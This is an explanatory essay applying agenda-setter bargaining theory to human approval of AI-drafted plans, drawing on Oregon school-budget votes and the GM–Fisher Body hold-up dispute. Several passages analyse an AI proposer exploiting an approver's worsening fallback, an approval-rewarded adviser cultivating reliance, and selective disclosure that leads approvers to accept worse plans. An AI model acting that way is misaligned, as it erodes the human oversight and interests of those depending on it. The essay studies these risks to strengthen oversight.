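# Dependence on AI-drafted plans and the rising cost of refusing them

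## How a proposer gains when refusing gets worse

A person or organisation depends on AI-drafted plans when they approve what an AI system drafts and would struggle to manage without it. The system might draft a budget, a repair schedule or a software change, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. The right to refuse gives that person less control when the consequences of refusing are worse, which weakens the usual argument that people stay in charge because they can always say no. A manager can send back a bad draft without much thought if staff could write a decent plan by Friday, but will probably approve it if the last human planner left two years ago.

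Economists and political scientists have studied this situation since the 1970s, mostly for voters and legislatures. In their models, a proposer drafts a plan that an approver can accept or reject but not rewrite. If the approver rejects it, a fallback takes effect, which they usually call the status quo or the reversion. When AI drafts the plan, the proposer may be the AI model, the company that supplies it or the office that runs it.

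Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, describes a careful version of the AI arrangement, which he calls an open agency. Generative models draft several different plans in response to a prompt, other models criticise and compare the drafts, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in pieces, each with its own budget and schedule. A related essay, *Role Architectures*, states that "choice is a human function", with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain. Drexler defines the roles but not the systems that fill them, so a very capable model could hold any of the drafting or checking jobs.

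When people choose among AI-drafted plans, they reject most of them. That is much of the arrangement's appeal, because nobody has to trust one opaque agent that both plans and acts. Whether people can reasonably reject every draft depends on their fallback, which is what happens if they choose none. The theory of fallbacks is nearly fifty years old.

### The 1978 model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that in many places a school board or a bureau writes the budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. In the earlier standard account of voting on public spending, competing politicians keep moving towards the voter in the middle, so she gets what she wants.

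Their model, now known as the setter model, assumes that only one body may propose and that voters must accept or reject its offer as it stands, in a single vote. In the model, the law fixes what happens if they reject it, and the proposer cannot change that. The proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept and wants as much spending as it can get. Romer and Rosenthal did not mean this last assumption as a criticism. They noted that a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town.

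A small example shows what follows. Say the approver would ideally spend 10 and dislikes any other amount in proportion to its distance from 10. Suppose the fallback is 8. Refusing leaves the approver 2 short, so any plan within 2 of the ideal is at least as good as refusing, which means anything from 8 to 12. A proposer who wants more asks for 12, and the approver, now 2 over instead of 2 under, has no reason to turn it down. (A proposer worried about ties can ask for 11.99.)

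If the fallback drops to 2, refusing leaves the approver 8 below the ideal. The approver will therefore accept anything from 2 to 18, so the proposer asks for 18.

The plan grew by 6 between the two cases only because the result of refusing got worse. Nobody's preferences changed, and nothing became more expensive. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the general rule for an approver who judges plans by their distance from an ideal. If the ideal is p and the fallback is q, with q below p, the approver accepts anything from q up to 2p − q. Lowering the fallback by one unit therefore raises the largest plan that can pass by one unit. The approver is indifferent between accepting and refusing that plan in both cases, but is much worse off in the second, where the outcome is 8 from the ideal instead of 2.

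In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, which it must demolish to build the new one. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement when the old bridge is in worse condition. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition wouldn't affect the right size of the new one, provided the new one is worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, the expensive replacement passes even though every voter would prefer a cheaper one. Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing this with school-budget votes in Oregon, where the legal fallback if voters rejected a budget varied widely between districts.

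They also concluded that voters can be better off if the proposer may levy some tax without asking them. When every tax needs a vote, rejecting a proposal means zero spending, which is a terrible fallback for something like schools. For the same reason, they were wary of zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their whole budgets every five years. An agency whose work legislators cannot do without may gain from a rule under which it could be closed.

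A rule that no AI-drafted action goes ahead without human sign-off has the same structure. If last month's plan stays in effect when the approver refuses to sign, the approver is in a decent position. But if refusing means that no action is taken, and inaction would be disastrous, the proposer can use that prospect as a threat to get its plan approved.

Approval records may not show any of this. A proposer who knows the approver's limits never submits a plan the approver would refuse, so the basic model has no refusals, whether the fallback is 8 or 2. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the number of vetoes is no guide to how much power the veto carries. An office that signs 99% of its AI-drafted plans might do so because the system follows its wishes closely or because it has no acceptable alternative.

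### Where the proposer's gain stops

The proposer never asks for more than it wants. If its ideal is 15 and the fallback is 2, it proposes 15, even though the approver would accept up to 18. The approver then ends up 3 better off than by refusing.

The proposer gains nothing from the power to draft if the fallback is high enough. If the fallback is 10, the approver will reject any increase. If it is 13, the approver would like a cut, but a proposer who wants more has no reason to draft one, so the amount stays at 13.

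This assumes that plans differ only in amount. Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*, add quality, meaning things everybody likes, such as lower costs or competent administration. A lone proposer can use quality to win concessions from the approver. In the simple distance arithmetic, if the approver values good drafting at 3, the proposer can pass 13 against a fallback of 10. This version seems more realistic for AI, since people buy the system for skilful drafting.

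Competition removes most of this gain. If a second proposer may also offer a plan, one of them can undercut 18 by offering 17, the other can offer 14, and the bidding ends near 10. Romer and Rosenthal's voters are stuck because nobody else may propose an alternative. Hirsch and Shotts report from their earlier work that when plans also differ in quality, competition stops a proposer from using all of its good drafting to extract concessions. The benefit of competition is largest when the rivals want opposite things.

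Drexler's design makes the models compete. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he answers the worry that they might collude by pointing to adversarial roles, diverse training and restricted communication. This is a reasonable answer for components inside one system, but these measures do less about interests the components share. Five models from one supplier could compete hard over the details of a plan while all favouring plans that keep the customer with that supplier.

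Holding out for a better offer does not help if the proposer knows the approver's tastes. Cameron and McCarty report a 2002 result by Primo that repeating the bargaining, even forever, leaves the offers unchanged, because a proposer who is refused makes the same offer again. The approver does better when the proposer is unsure which plans she would refuse. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden find in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) that such a proposer often does best by offering a menu of plans, and that the approver frequently gets her first choice.

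Committees are in a weaker position against a proposer than individuals are. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a proposer who makes several proposals in a row, each tailored to what the previous vote left in place. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many realistic settings, the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever fallback the members started with. So a board facing a stream of AI-drafted motions cannot count on a good initial fallback to protect it.

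### A planner that means well and makes mistakes

So far the proposer has wanted something the approver did not. Take that away, and a poor fallback still does damage.

Suppose an AI planner wants exactly what the approver wants, but the value of its plans varies uniformly between 0 and 100. The approver sees one plan, can tell what it is worth, and accepts it if it beats the fallback, which is worth f. With probability f/100, the plan is worse than the fallback and the approver gets f. Otherwise, the approver gets a plan worth (f + 100)/2 on average. The approver's expected result is therefore 50 + f²/200.

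At f = 60, the approver refuses six plans in ten and keeps 60 each time. The other four are worth 80 on average, so the approver expects 68 overall. At f = 20, the approver refuses two in ten and expects 52. An approver who signed everything unread would expect 50 in either case. The fall in f therefore reduces the value of being able to refuse from 18 points to 2, although nobody took away the right to refuse or tried to exploit its weakness.

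The planner also looks more useful as the approver's fallback gets worse. With a fallback of 60, the planner adds 8 points to what the approver could get alone. With a fallback of 20, it adds 32. Anyone who measures the benefit of AI by comparing current results with and without it would see that benefit quadruple, even though the actual result fell from 68 to 52.

A second opinion also helps the approver. If the approver sees two plans with independent errors and takes the best of the two plans and the fallback, the expected value is about 73.9 with a fallback of 60 and 66.9 with a fallback of 20. The worse fallback then lowers the expected value by 7 points instead of 16. This result depends heavily on the errors being independent, which they would not be if both plans came from copies of one model.

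The arithmetic so far assumes that the approver can tell a good plan from a bad one, which real approvers often can't. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies what happens without that ability. A proposer privately sees several workable plans and puts one forward. In the paper's worked example, a plan gives the proposer some amount x, averaging 1, and gives the approver 2 − x, while refusal gives both zero. About 86% of plans would benefit both sides. An approver who can never evaluate the plan should still accept if the proposer had three or fewer to pick from. With four or more, she should refuse, because the proposer's favourite leaves her worse off on average than refusing.

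If the approver has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the plan, and the proposer has eight to choose from, the proposer offers a mutually beneficial plan about 84% of the time. Only 34% of proposals pass, so most of the refused plans would have benefited both sides. Letting the approver choose from a broad menu can help both sides, though Ali and colleagues find that a narrow menu can make matters worse.

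In the same example, where the approver can never judge the plan, suppose her fallback drops from 0 to −1. She should now accept blindly even when the proposer has ten plans to pick from. She can then expect about −0.93, which is slightly better than refusing but clearly worse than the 0 she could once have kept by refusing. Her suspicion is still well founded, but acting on it would now leave her worse off.

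### Better plans or a worse fallback

Refusing an AI's plans could leave people worse off than it used to because the plans got better or because people got worse at working without them. People often say that refusing has become worse without saying why. The table uses made-up values, with unaided work starting at 100.

| | Unaided work | AI plan | Cost of refusing | Worst plan worth accepting |
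|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plans improve | 100 | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| Unaided work declines | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

In both rows, the approver would lose 40 by switching the system off. But in the top row the approver has gained 40 and could return to 100 at any time, so a selfish proposer could take that gain but no more. In the bottom row the approver has gained nothing, and a selfish proposer could push the result down to 60.

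The decline can happen through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose the value of unaided work falls from 100 to 85 to 60 over a few years, while the approver accepts plans worth 105, then 90, then 65. Each approval is better than refusing at the time, but the approver ends up with a plan worth 65, when unaided work was once worth 100.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a bargaining model on this distinction between how well off each side would be if the two had never met and how well off each would be if talks between them failed. Bargaining guarantees a party only what it would have if talks failed. In his notation, people who had b before AI fall back on (1 − δ)b if bargaining fails, so the drop from 100 to 60 is a δ of 0.4. Mohseni has in mind losses from conflict, or from competition for land and energy, rather than from forgotten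 skills, but the arithmetic is the same. In either case, an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to everyone and still leave the weaker side worse off than when it started.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models how relying on AI can erode a worker's skill. In the model, skill grows with practice and fades when the AI does the work. A worker who hands over a fraction u of their working time settles at a skill level of S(1 − u), where S is their full potential. If they hand over 40% of their time, their unaided output eventually falls from 100 to 60.

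Caosun and Aral show that a decision-maker who fully anticipates the skill loss may still adopt the tool, because the gains come before the losses. With the parameter values they use for one of their charts and a tool of middling strength, the worker ends up using the tool for an eighth of the work. Output settles at about 98, compared with 100 before adoption. That loss is small, but giving up the tool would reduce output further, to 87.5. A sufficiently strong tool leaves the worker permanently better off than before adoption.

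How far real people follow the model is less certain. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI decision support brought early gains but also a gradual dulling of judgement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and cites an OECD synthesis, which found that in several studies people did better while they had generative AI and showed no advantage, or did worse, once they lost access. It also rightly cautions that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking do not show that anyone's skill declined. No advantage after losing access is consistent with an unchanged fallback, and only worse results than before they had AI would show a decline.

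### Whose interests the plan serves

A bad fallback lets a proposer extract more, but the proposer must also want to. A proposer whose ideal is also 10 offers 10 whether the fallback is 8 or 2. The risk of extraction therefore depends on whose interests an AI-drafted plan reflects, and there are at least three candidates.

The model itself may have been trained towards something other than the approver's good. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses an AI that can only give advice, which people tend to consider safe because they are free to ignore it. He replies that people may be free to ignore advice in a single exchange, but their reliance builds up over many. In his model, following advice today raises the share of behaviour that follows advice tomorrow. As that share rises, the result a person can guarantee by their own choices gets worse or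 at best stays the same, provided the AI can recommend anything the person could have done.

An adviser rewarded for approval in each round then has a reason to cultivate reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy for such an adviser includes cultivating reliance in sixteen-round sessions but not in fifteen-round ones. He holds the person's unaided ability constant, so any loss of skill would be an additional effect.

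Drexler would dispute that the drafting model needs any such aim, because he thinks AI systems can do bounded tasks without open-ended goals of their own. Even if he is right, the supplier still has interests, such as raising prices and keeping customers. Economists call it hold-up when a seller waits until the buyer has invested in the relationship and then asks for better terms.

The office that runs the system may be the most common source of trouble, and the least malicious. In Caosun and Aral's paper, a manager who answers for this quarter's output chooses more AI use than the worker would, because the worker bears the loss of skill over a whole career. The manager means no harm, but the worker ends up worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI, which is the trap in the paper's title. Like the school superintendent of 1978, this manager is sincere and well informed but has a different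 view of how much is enough.

These interests may not appear on the organisation chart. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction by the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the right to approve the plan.

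### How refusal weakens

Refusing can become too costly, other people can stop believing in it, or there can be no time to do it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps both its legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but finds it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper's remedies are independent fallback systems, people who still know the work, and tested procedures for switching over. Competitors can also make refusing harder. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), rivals will outpace those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions. A firm's fallback can then lose value each year as the market changes, even if its staff remain as skilled as ever.

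The proposer's belief about the fallback matters because the proposer drafts the plan to avoid a refusal. In the 1978 model the approver never actually refuses, because the proposer knows that 13 would fail and asks for 12. If the proposer believes the fallback is 2 when it is really 8, it asks for 18, the approver refuses, and both are left with 8. The approver is no worse off than with 12, but the proposer is, and the approver has had to actually refuse to limit the plan. The proposer can also make the opposite mistake and offer 12 instead of 18 to an approver whose fallback is 2, believing it to be 8.

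A refusal is credible when the approver would carry it out at the time of the decision because accepting would be worse. Announcing it in advance is not enough, since the best promise to make today can be a bad one to keep later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

The 1978 model leaves out time, so its approver can always compare the plan with the fallback. Suppose 200 plans arrive in an hour and each takes ten minutes to judge. One person can judge six in that hour. What happens to the other 194 depends on a setting somebody chose earlier. If unanswered plans go ahead, the quality of the fallback makes no difference. If they wait, waiting is the fallback, and it may be a bad one.

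*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action once AI agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to an action's risk and reversibility, along with batch review and AI-assisted oversight. These measures let the approver focus on the plans that most need attention. But *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that once AI-run operations set the pace, keeping up requires still more AI, and an approver who can review plans only with an AI's help now depends on a second system.

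## What happened in Oregon when the fallback for school budgets changed

The setter model is hard to check because researchers rarely know what would have happened after a refusal. Oregon's school budgets were an exception. For decades, state law fixed what each district could spend if voters rejected its budget. In 1987, the state changed the rule for every district at once.

The old rule went back to 1916. In Romer and Rosenthal's slightly simplified formula, a district could levy a base amount, reflecting its spending in 1916, plus 6% a year, compounded. A district with a base of $10,000 could therefore levy about $246,000 in 1971 without a vote. Many districts had a base of zero, so they could levy nothing without a vote. A board that wanted more than its limit had to ask the voters every year.

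A town's school spending in 1916 had little to do with what its residents wanted in 1971, so economists found the rule very useful. If two similar towns had different fallbacks and different budgets, the fallback was a plausible reason for the difference in budgets.

### Budget votes in 1971

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (*If at First You Don't Succeed*, 1982) studied 111 Oregon districts that held votes on their budgets for 1971–72. The law allowed up to six attempts that year. Voters passed 69 budgets at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Voters in every district eventually approved a budget, though those in 42 districts had refused at least once.

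Voters had good reason to worry about refusing for too long. Schools had closed nine times since 1976 because voters would not approve the money, according to *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in September 1987. That was not many for a state with about 300 districts, but voters elsewhere could see that the threat was real.

Ladha and colleagues estimated how the fallback affected what boards asked for. The threat was strongest when the fallback, as voters saw it, was below about $211 per student, compared with an average proposal of $957. Boards with a fallback just below that threshold asked for about 14% more than boards with one just above it. Given the standard errors, the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about $135 to $290, and the difference in proposals anywhere from 4% to 25%.

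This supports the setter model, but in a cruder form than the simple version, where every dollar off the fallback adds a dollar to the largest plan that can pass. Ladha and colleagues assume that all fallbacks below the threshold are equally threatening, since the schools cannot open under any of them. Above the threshold, the theory does not settle whether a better fallback should raise or lower the board's request if the board cannot predict turnout.

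The votes fit the model too. A board that asks for as much as voters will accept should win narrowly, and the average yes vote at the first attempt was 53.5%. Boards also made mistakes, which the basic model rules out. Ladha and colleagues calculate that asking for $50 too much per student would cut the expected yes vote to 44.6%. They estimate that a typical error was about $40 either way. Many of the 42 first refusals may therefore have happened because boards misjudged their voters.

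Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 districts in New York State, where voters rejected 142 budgets at the first vote. Large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the voter in the middle wanted. So under the same voting rule, how far budgets exceeded what that voter wanted varied with who held the power to propose them. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

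### A fallback that voters misjudged

A district that lost its budget vote still received state aid. In the 1971 sample, the average fallback was $258 per student from local sources and $229 from the state. Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters behaved as if they overlooked about 97% of the state money. On average, they acted as though rejecting the budget would leave about $265 per student, when it would leave $487.

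Boards gained from this in two ways. They could spend the aid on top of whatever local budget the voters approved, which raised proposed spending by about 30%. The mistake also made refusing look worse than it was. In a district with a local fallback of $100 and average state aid, the real fallback is $329, well above the $211 threshold, but voters think it is about $107 and vote as though the schools might close. If voters had counted the aid properly, nearly every district in the sample would have been above the threshold.

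Ladha and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of budgets, without asking voters what they knew, so something else could explain part of the result. Their estimate closely matches the one in *Asymmetric information and agenda control* (Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982), but this is only mildly reassuring because both studies use the same spending equation.

An AI planner could also benefit when people underestimate their fallback, even if everything it states is true. Suppose a hospital's system drafts next month's rota, with a warning that 40 shifts will go unfilled if the manager rejects it. That may be true if nobody does anything, but the warning omits that ward sisters used to fill those shifts by phone. Oregon's voters underestimated their fallback by nearly half even though it was on public record, and most offices have never worked out what theirs is.

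*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) analyses a proposer who also chooses what the approver learns. At first, neither side knows how much change would suit the approver. The proposer can design any test to find out, but cannot fake the result. The proposer does best by revealing nothing if the approver is certain to want some increase, but can gain by revealing a little if the approver might want a cut.

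To see how much the proposer can gain, suppose the approver's ideal change is equally likely to be anything from a cut of 9 to a rise of 9. The proposer wants a rise of 9, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. With no information, the approver's best guess is that her ideal is no change, so she refuses every increase. The proposer's best test reveals only whether her ideal is above −3, which it is two times in three. When it is, her best guess becomes a rise of 3 and she will accept a rise of up to 6, so the proposer asks for 6.

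In half the cases where she accepts, she would have been better off with no change. Although everything she learned was true, on average she does no better than if she had refused every time.

Approvers who know they lack information are harder to exploit. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, studied a proposer who alone knows what a rejection would bring, so voters look for clues in the proposal itself. Banks (1993), in *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model*, gave voters private preferences as well and found that the proposer asks for less than it would if voters knew the fallback. This is probably because a proposer facing a terrible fallback has more to lose from a refusal, so a modest request is a believable sign that refusing would go badly. Oregon's voters seem not to have realised that they lacked information, so their boards had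 no need to ask for less.

Approvers can also learn from seeing who spends money or effort to influence a decision. Lupia (1992) showed that noticing this can bring poorly informed voters closer to the choice they would make with full information. If the teachers' union and the taxpayers' association both spend heavily on a school levy, a voter can learn something about it without reading the budget. Few AI-drafted plans have an organised opposition, so a manager who approves them seldom gets this kind of help.

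### The safety net

In May 1987, Oregon's voters approved a constitutional amendment that became known as the safety net. According to 50 Constitutions' *Section 11a*, a school district could now levy, without voter approval, as much for operating purposes as it had levied the year before. For a district with a base of zero, the fallback rose from almost nothing to the previous year's budget.

The setter model predicts that the board can get a larger budget when a refusal would leave the district with less. Suppose rising costs mean that the deciding voter now wants to spend 20. If the district gets nothing after a refusal, the board can get 40. If the district instead keeps last year's budget of 18, the board can get only 22.

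Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used the reform to test the model again. They compared budget votes under the old rule with votes from 1987 to 1990, when the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that this safety net sharply limited boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

This is better evidence than the 1971 comparison because the reform changed the fallback while the towns stayed the same. In 1971, a town with a low base might have differed from its neighbours in ways the data missed. But the reform took effect everywhere on one date and lasted only a few years, so some of the change in budgets could have come from the state's timber economy, which had been struggling.

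Voters also stuck to their refusals more often. In the first autumn, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 65,000 students, were running on the safety net. Only nine closures had occurred in the previous eleven years. The comparison is rough, since a district could fail to get a budget passed and still keep its schools open, but many more voters were evidently willing to accept the result of a refusal when the schools would at least open.

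The Christian Science Monitor reported on the resulting cuts. Hillsboro cut 50 teachers and stopped funding all sports, including a state-champion football team. La Grande dropped band, choir, drama and transport for rural students. Critics began to call the amendment a "safety noose".

Districts that stayed on the fallback became worse off because the amendment froze the levy in dollars. If costs rise 5% a year, a frozen budget buys about 9% less after two years. Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, reported that 48 districts were on the safety net by May 1989. One of them, in Josephine County, had laid off 65 employees in two years, had no music, art or physical-education teachers, and had stopped all its school buses for a time. State officials created a category called "All Options Exhausted" for eight districts that had spent their reserves to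 stay open.

Tying the fallback to last year's plan locks in whatever the proposer extracted earlier. If a board once used the threat of closure to win 18 from voters who wanted 10, the district can now keep levying 18 without asking them. The rule also penalizes districts for lowering their levies. Gresham and Oregon City suffered badly because they had used other funds to lower their levies the year before, and the lower figure became their fallback. A manager who falls back on last month's AI-drafted plan would face both problems. That plan may already contain things she accepted only because she had no alternative, and if it was unusually restrained, refusing the next plan would be more painful.

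Oregon voters several times rejected measures that would have given school districts a better permanent fallback. In May 1974, 69% voted against new tax bases starting from 1974 budgets, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon School District Tax Base Limitations, Measure 3 (May 1974)*. In May 1989, 59% voted against giving permanent, up-to-date bases to the 100 districts without them, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. Voters can in theory gain by letting a board levy some tax without asking them, but they may reasonably prefer a weak veto to none at all. The 1989 measure would also have raised property taxes in about a third of districts, and its campaign manager thought that some voters saw it as a step towards a state sales tax.

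Corcoran and colleagues studied a period that ended in 1990, when voters capped property taxes through Measure 5. Voters then rejected a sales tax for schools by three to one, Sommerfeld reported in *Oregon Voters Defeat Tax Hike for Schools* (1993). According to the University of Oregon, the property tax limits of the 1990s left the state to provide most school funding from a volatile budget. Decisions about school funding largely moved from local voters to the state government.

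### Asking again after a refusal

Oregon's school boards could propose another budget after voters rejected one. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) concluded that a board unsure who will turn out should propose a high budget first, then a lower one if it loses.

Suppose a budget of 12 has a 90% chance of passing, a budget of 14 has a 50% chance, and the fallback is 2. With one vote, asking for 12 gives the board 11 on average and asking for 14 gives it 8, so it asks for 12. With two votes, it can ask for 14 first and then for 12 if that fails, which gives it 12.5 on average, compared with 11.9 if it asks for 12 both times. The board can risk asking for more at first because a first defeat now leaves it with 11 on average instead of 2.

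Limiting the number of levy elections would therefore restrain school boards. But Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)* records that voters rejected a proposal to allow only two a year unless voters petitioned for more.

The 1971 boards barely lowered their requests after a defeat. Of the 42 that lost their first vote, 16 resubmitted the same figure and 3 raised it slightly. Only 10 cut it by more than 2%. The average request in these districts fell from $985 to $973 per student, or about 1%. Ladha and colleagues also tested whether boards used the size of a defeat to correct the next proposal. On a scale from 0 for no learning to 1 for full correction, their estimate was 0.22, with a standard error of the same size. With so few repeated votes, they could easily have missed some learning, but the raw figures clearly show that the cuts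 were small.

Ladha and colleagues suspect that the same budgets passed later because the voters changed. They cite a Michigan district where a budget lost and then passed unchanged, apparently because more women with school-age children voted. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even as turnout rose sharply, which suggests that some people switched sides as closure approached. A board that expects a rejected budget to pass later has little reason to compromise.

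Voters in these districts did refuse at first, but their refusal didn't last. An approver is in a similar position if she sends back an AI-drafted plan on Monday and accepts it almost unchanged on Thursday, a day before the deadline. She would have a refusal on record but would have gained almost nothing from it.

Refusing can be more useful when the proposer does not know what the approver wants, because the approver can turn down a tolerable plan in the hope of a better one. A proposer that cannot commit to holding firm may then give way quickly. But *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that the proposer can avoid this through a strategy called leapfrogging.

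In a simple example, the fallback is 0 and the proposer wants 10. The approver wants either 4 or 7, and only she knows which. If she wants 4, she will accept anything up to 8, and if she wants 7, she would accept 10 if the only alternative were 0. But if the proposer opens at 10 and plans to drop to 8 after a refusal, he won't get 10, because an approver who wants 7 will wait for the 8.

Suppose the proposer instead opens with a little under 4. An approver who wants 4 accepts. One who wants 7 refuses, since 10 is no further from her ideal than the offer is, and her refusal reveals that she wants 7. The proposer can then hold out for 10, so refusing a modest plan leads to a much larger one. This strategy is worthwhile if the proposer thinks it at least two-thirds likely that she wants 7.

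Ali, Kartik and Kleiner also find outcomes in which the proposer compromises early and the approver gets roughly what she wants. Rational behaviour alone does not determine which outcome occurs, so the customs of an office may matter a good deal.

Requiring more people to agree does not always help the people whose approval is needed. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) models a committee whose members each have partial information. A higher voting threshold can force the proposer to make any follow-up offer smaller. Members who want a large change then have less reason to wait for that offer, so they may accept a bigger first proposal than under a lower threshold.

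### Several proposals before a deadline

The school boards put one number to a vote, and the fallback stayed the same all year. A proposer has far more power when its plan has many parts and each approved plan becomes the fallback for the next vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali and colleagues illustrate this with a proposer and four possible policies, labeled A to D here. The proposer likes A best, then B, then C, and D is the initial fallback. Three members decide by majority.

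| Member | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | D, A, B, C |
| Second | B, C, D, A |
| Third | C, D, A, B |

All three members prefer D to A. If the proposer has three rounds, they end up with A anyway.

In the last round, the proposer offers the plan it likes best among those that can pass. If D is still in place, the proposer offers C, which the second and third members prefer to D. If C is in place, the proposer offers B, and if B is in place, it offers A. Each of these offers wins two votes out of three.

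In the first round, the proposer offers C against D. If members accept, the two remaining rounds take them from C to B to A. If they refuse, those rounds take them from D to C to B. So they are choosing between ending at A and ending at B, and the first and third members prefer A. Those two vote yes knowing where the process will end, because refusing would not keep D.

This requires a known deadline. Earlier research found that the proposer has much less power if talks can go on indefinitely, and Ali and colleagues point out that a proposer without a natural deadline would gain by inventing one. The second requirement is a plan with enough parts to trade against each other, typically three or more, or the ability to add side payments. With side payments, three rounds are enough under majority rule if no single member has a veto. A vote on one school-budget figure normally doesn't meet this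 second requirement, but a plan that covers staffing, suppliers, prices and schedules could.

This result is theoretical so far, and it assumes that the proposer knows how every member ranks the options. An AI system that has drafted a board's papers for years might come closer to knowing this than a committee chair does. The board could protect itself by requiring a return to the original fallback whenever it rejects a package, or by giving one member a veto.

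### When approval destroys the fallback

Under the old Oregon rule, approving one year's budget did not change the next year's fallback, but under the safety net, approving a larger budget raised it. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, approval instead makes the fallback worse, because the highway department must demolish the old bridge to build the new one. Their model covers only one vote, but if the department later asked for repair money, voters could no longer choose to keep the old bridge, and refusing might leave them with no safe crossing.

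An organisation that adopts an AI planner can end up in any of these positions. If it keeps a small planning team working on real plans, approving the AI's drafts does little harm to its fallback. If it dismisses the team and lets the old software licence lapse, it no longer has a fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal warned that zero-base budgeting can strengthen essential agencies, and thought this most likely when the legislators reviewing an agency are too busy to look closely. They expected a fallback above zero to control spending on important programmes better. Their warning also applies to how organisations review AI systems. A company might make every system reapply for approval each year and switch it off if the reviewers say no. If nobody can do the work without the system, the reviewers will probably approve it on whatever terms the supplier offers, even though the company may think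 it is being strict. The reviewers would have more control if a refusal sent the company back to last year's contract, or to a manual process that staff had recently used.

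## Fisher Body, General Motors and investments that tie a buyer to one supplier

State law set the fallbacks of Oregon's school districts, but a company usually shapes its own, often without meaning to, when it spends money on working with one supplier. Economists call spending a relationship-specific investment when it is worth much more with one partner than with any other. Such an investment can leave both sides better off, but whoever paid for it has more to lose if the relationship ends. The other side can use that to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

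For decades, economists' favourite example of such investments was General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, the company that made its car bodies. The standard account comes from *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). Around 1919, carmakers were moving from open, largely wooden bodies to closed, largely metal ones. To make the new bodies, Fisher needed expensive stamping equipment, much of which would fit only GM's cars. Fisher had little reason to buy it if GM could later insist on a lower price, so GM signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher.

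The contract protected Fisher but exposed GM to overcharging, since GM could no longer take its business elsewhere. The two companies therefore set the price at Fisher's costs (excluding interest on capital) plus 17.6%. Fisher could not charge GM more than it charged other carmakers for similar bodies, and price disputes would go to arbitration.

Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. Fisher made more bodies with each dollar of equipment but still collected its 17.6%, so GM thought the price had become too high. Fisher also refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly plants. According to Klein and colleagues, GM found the arrangement intolerable by 1924. It took over Fisher completely in 1926.

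### The dispute over what happened

In *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics*, Langlois (2018) counts at least five papers that attacked this account in 2000. One was *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* by Ronald Coase, who had visited GM as a student in the early 1930s. Coase (2000) argued that there was no hold-up. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, although a voting trust left the Fisher brothers in charge until 1924. Fisher had built its new plants near GM's, sometimes with GM's money. By 1924 three of the six brothers sat on GM's executive committee, and in 1925 one of them became head of Cadillac, which would have been unlikely if the brothers had been cheating GM.

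Coase also thought that long contracts and concern for future business normally deal with the problem. Another supplier, A. O. Smith, made car frames for GM with equipment specific to GM's cars, hundreds of miles from the assembly plants, and the two companies got along for decades without merging. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, likewise found that GM and Fisher had a relationship of trust rather than opportunism before 1926.

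GM merged with Fisher Body mainly to keep the Fisher brothers, according to Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*. From 1924 the brothers' pay depended on GM's results, so they had little to gain by overcharging it. The voting trust expired on the same day as their old employment contracts, and GM could then have outvoted them. Instead, in 1926 it paid $136 million in its own stock for shares with a market value of $92.3 million. Freeland concludes that the brothers did hold GM up, but only after the merger. *The holdup game* (2020) records that in 1934 William du Pont called their threat to leave together "almost a hold up".

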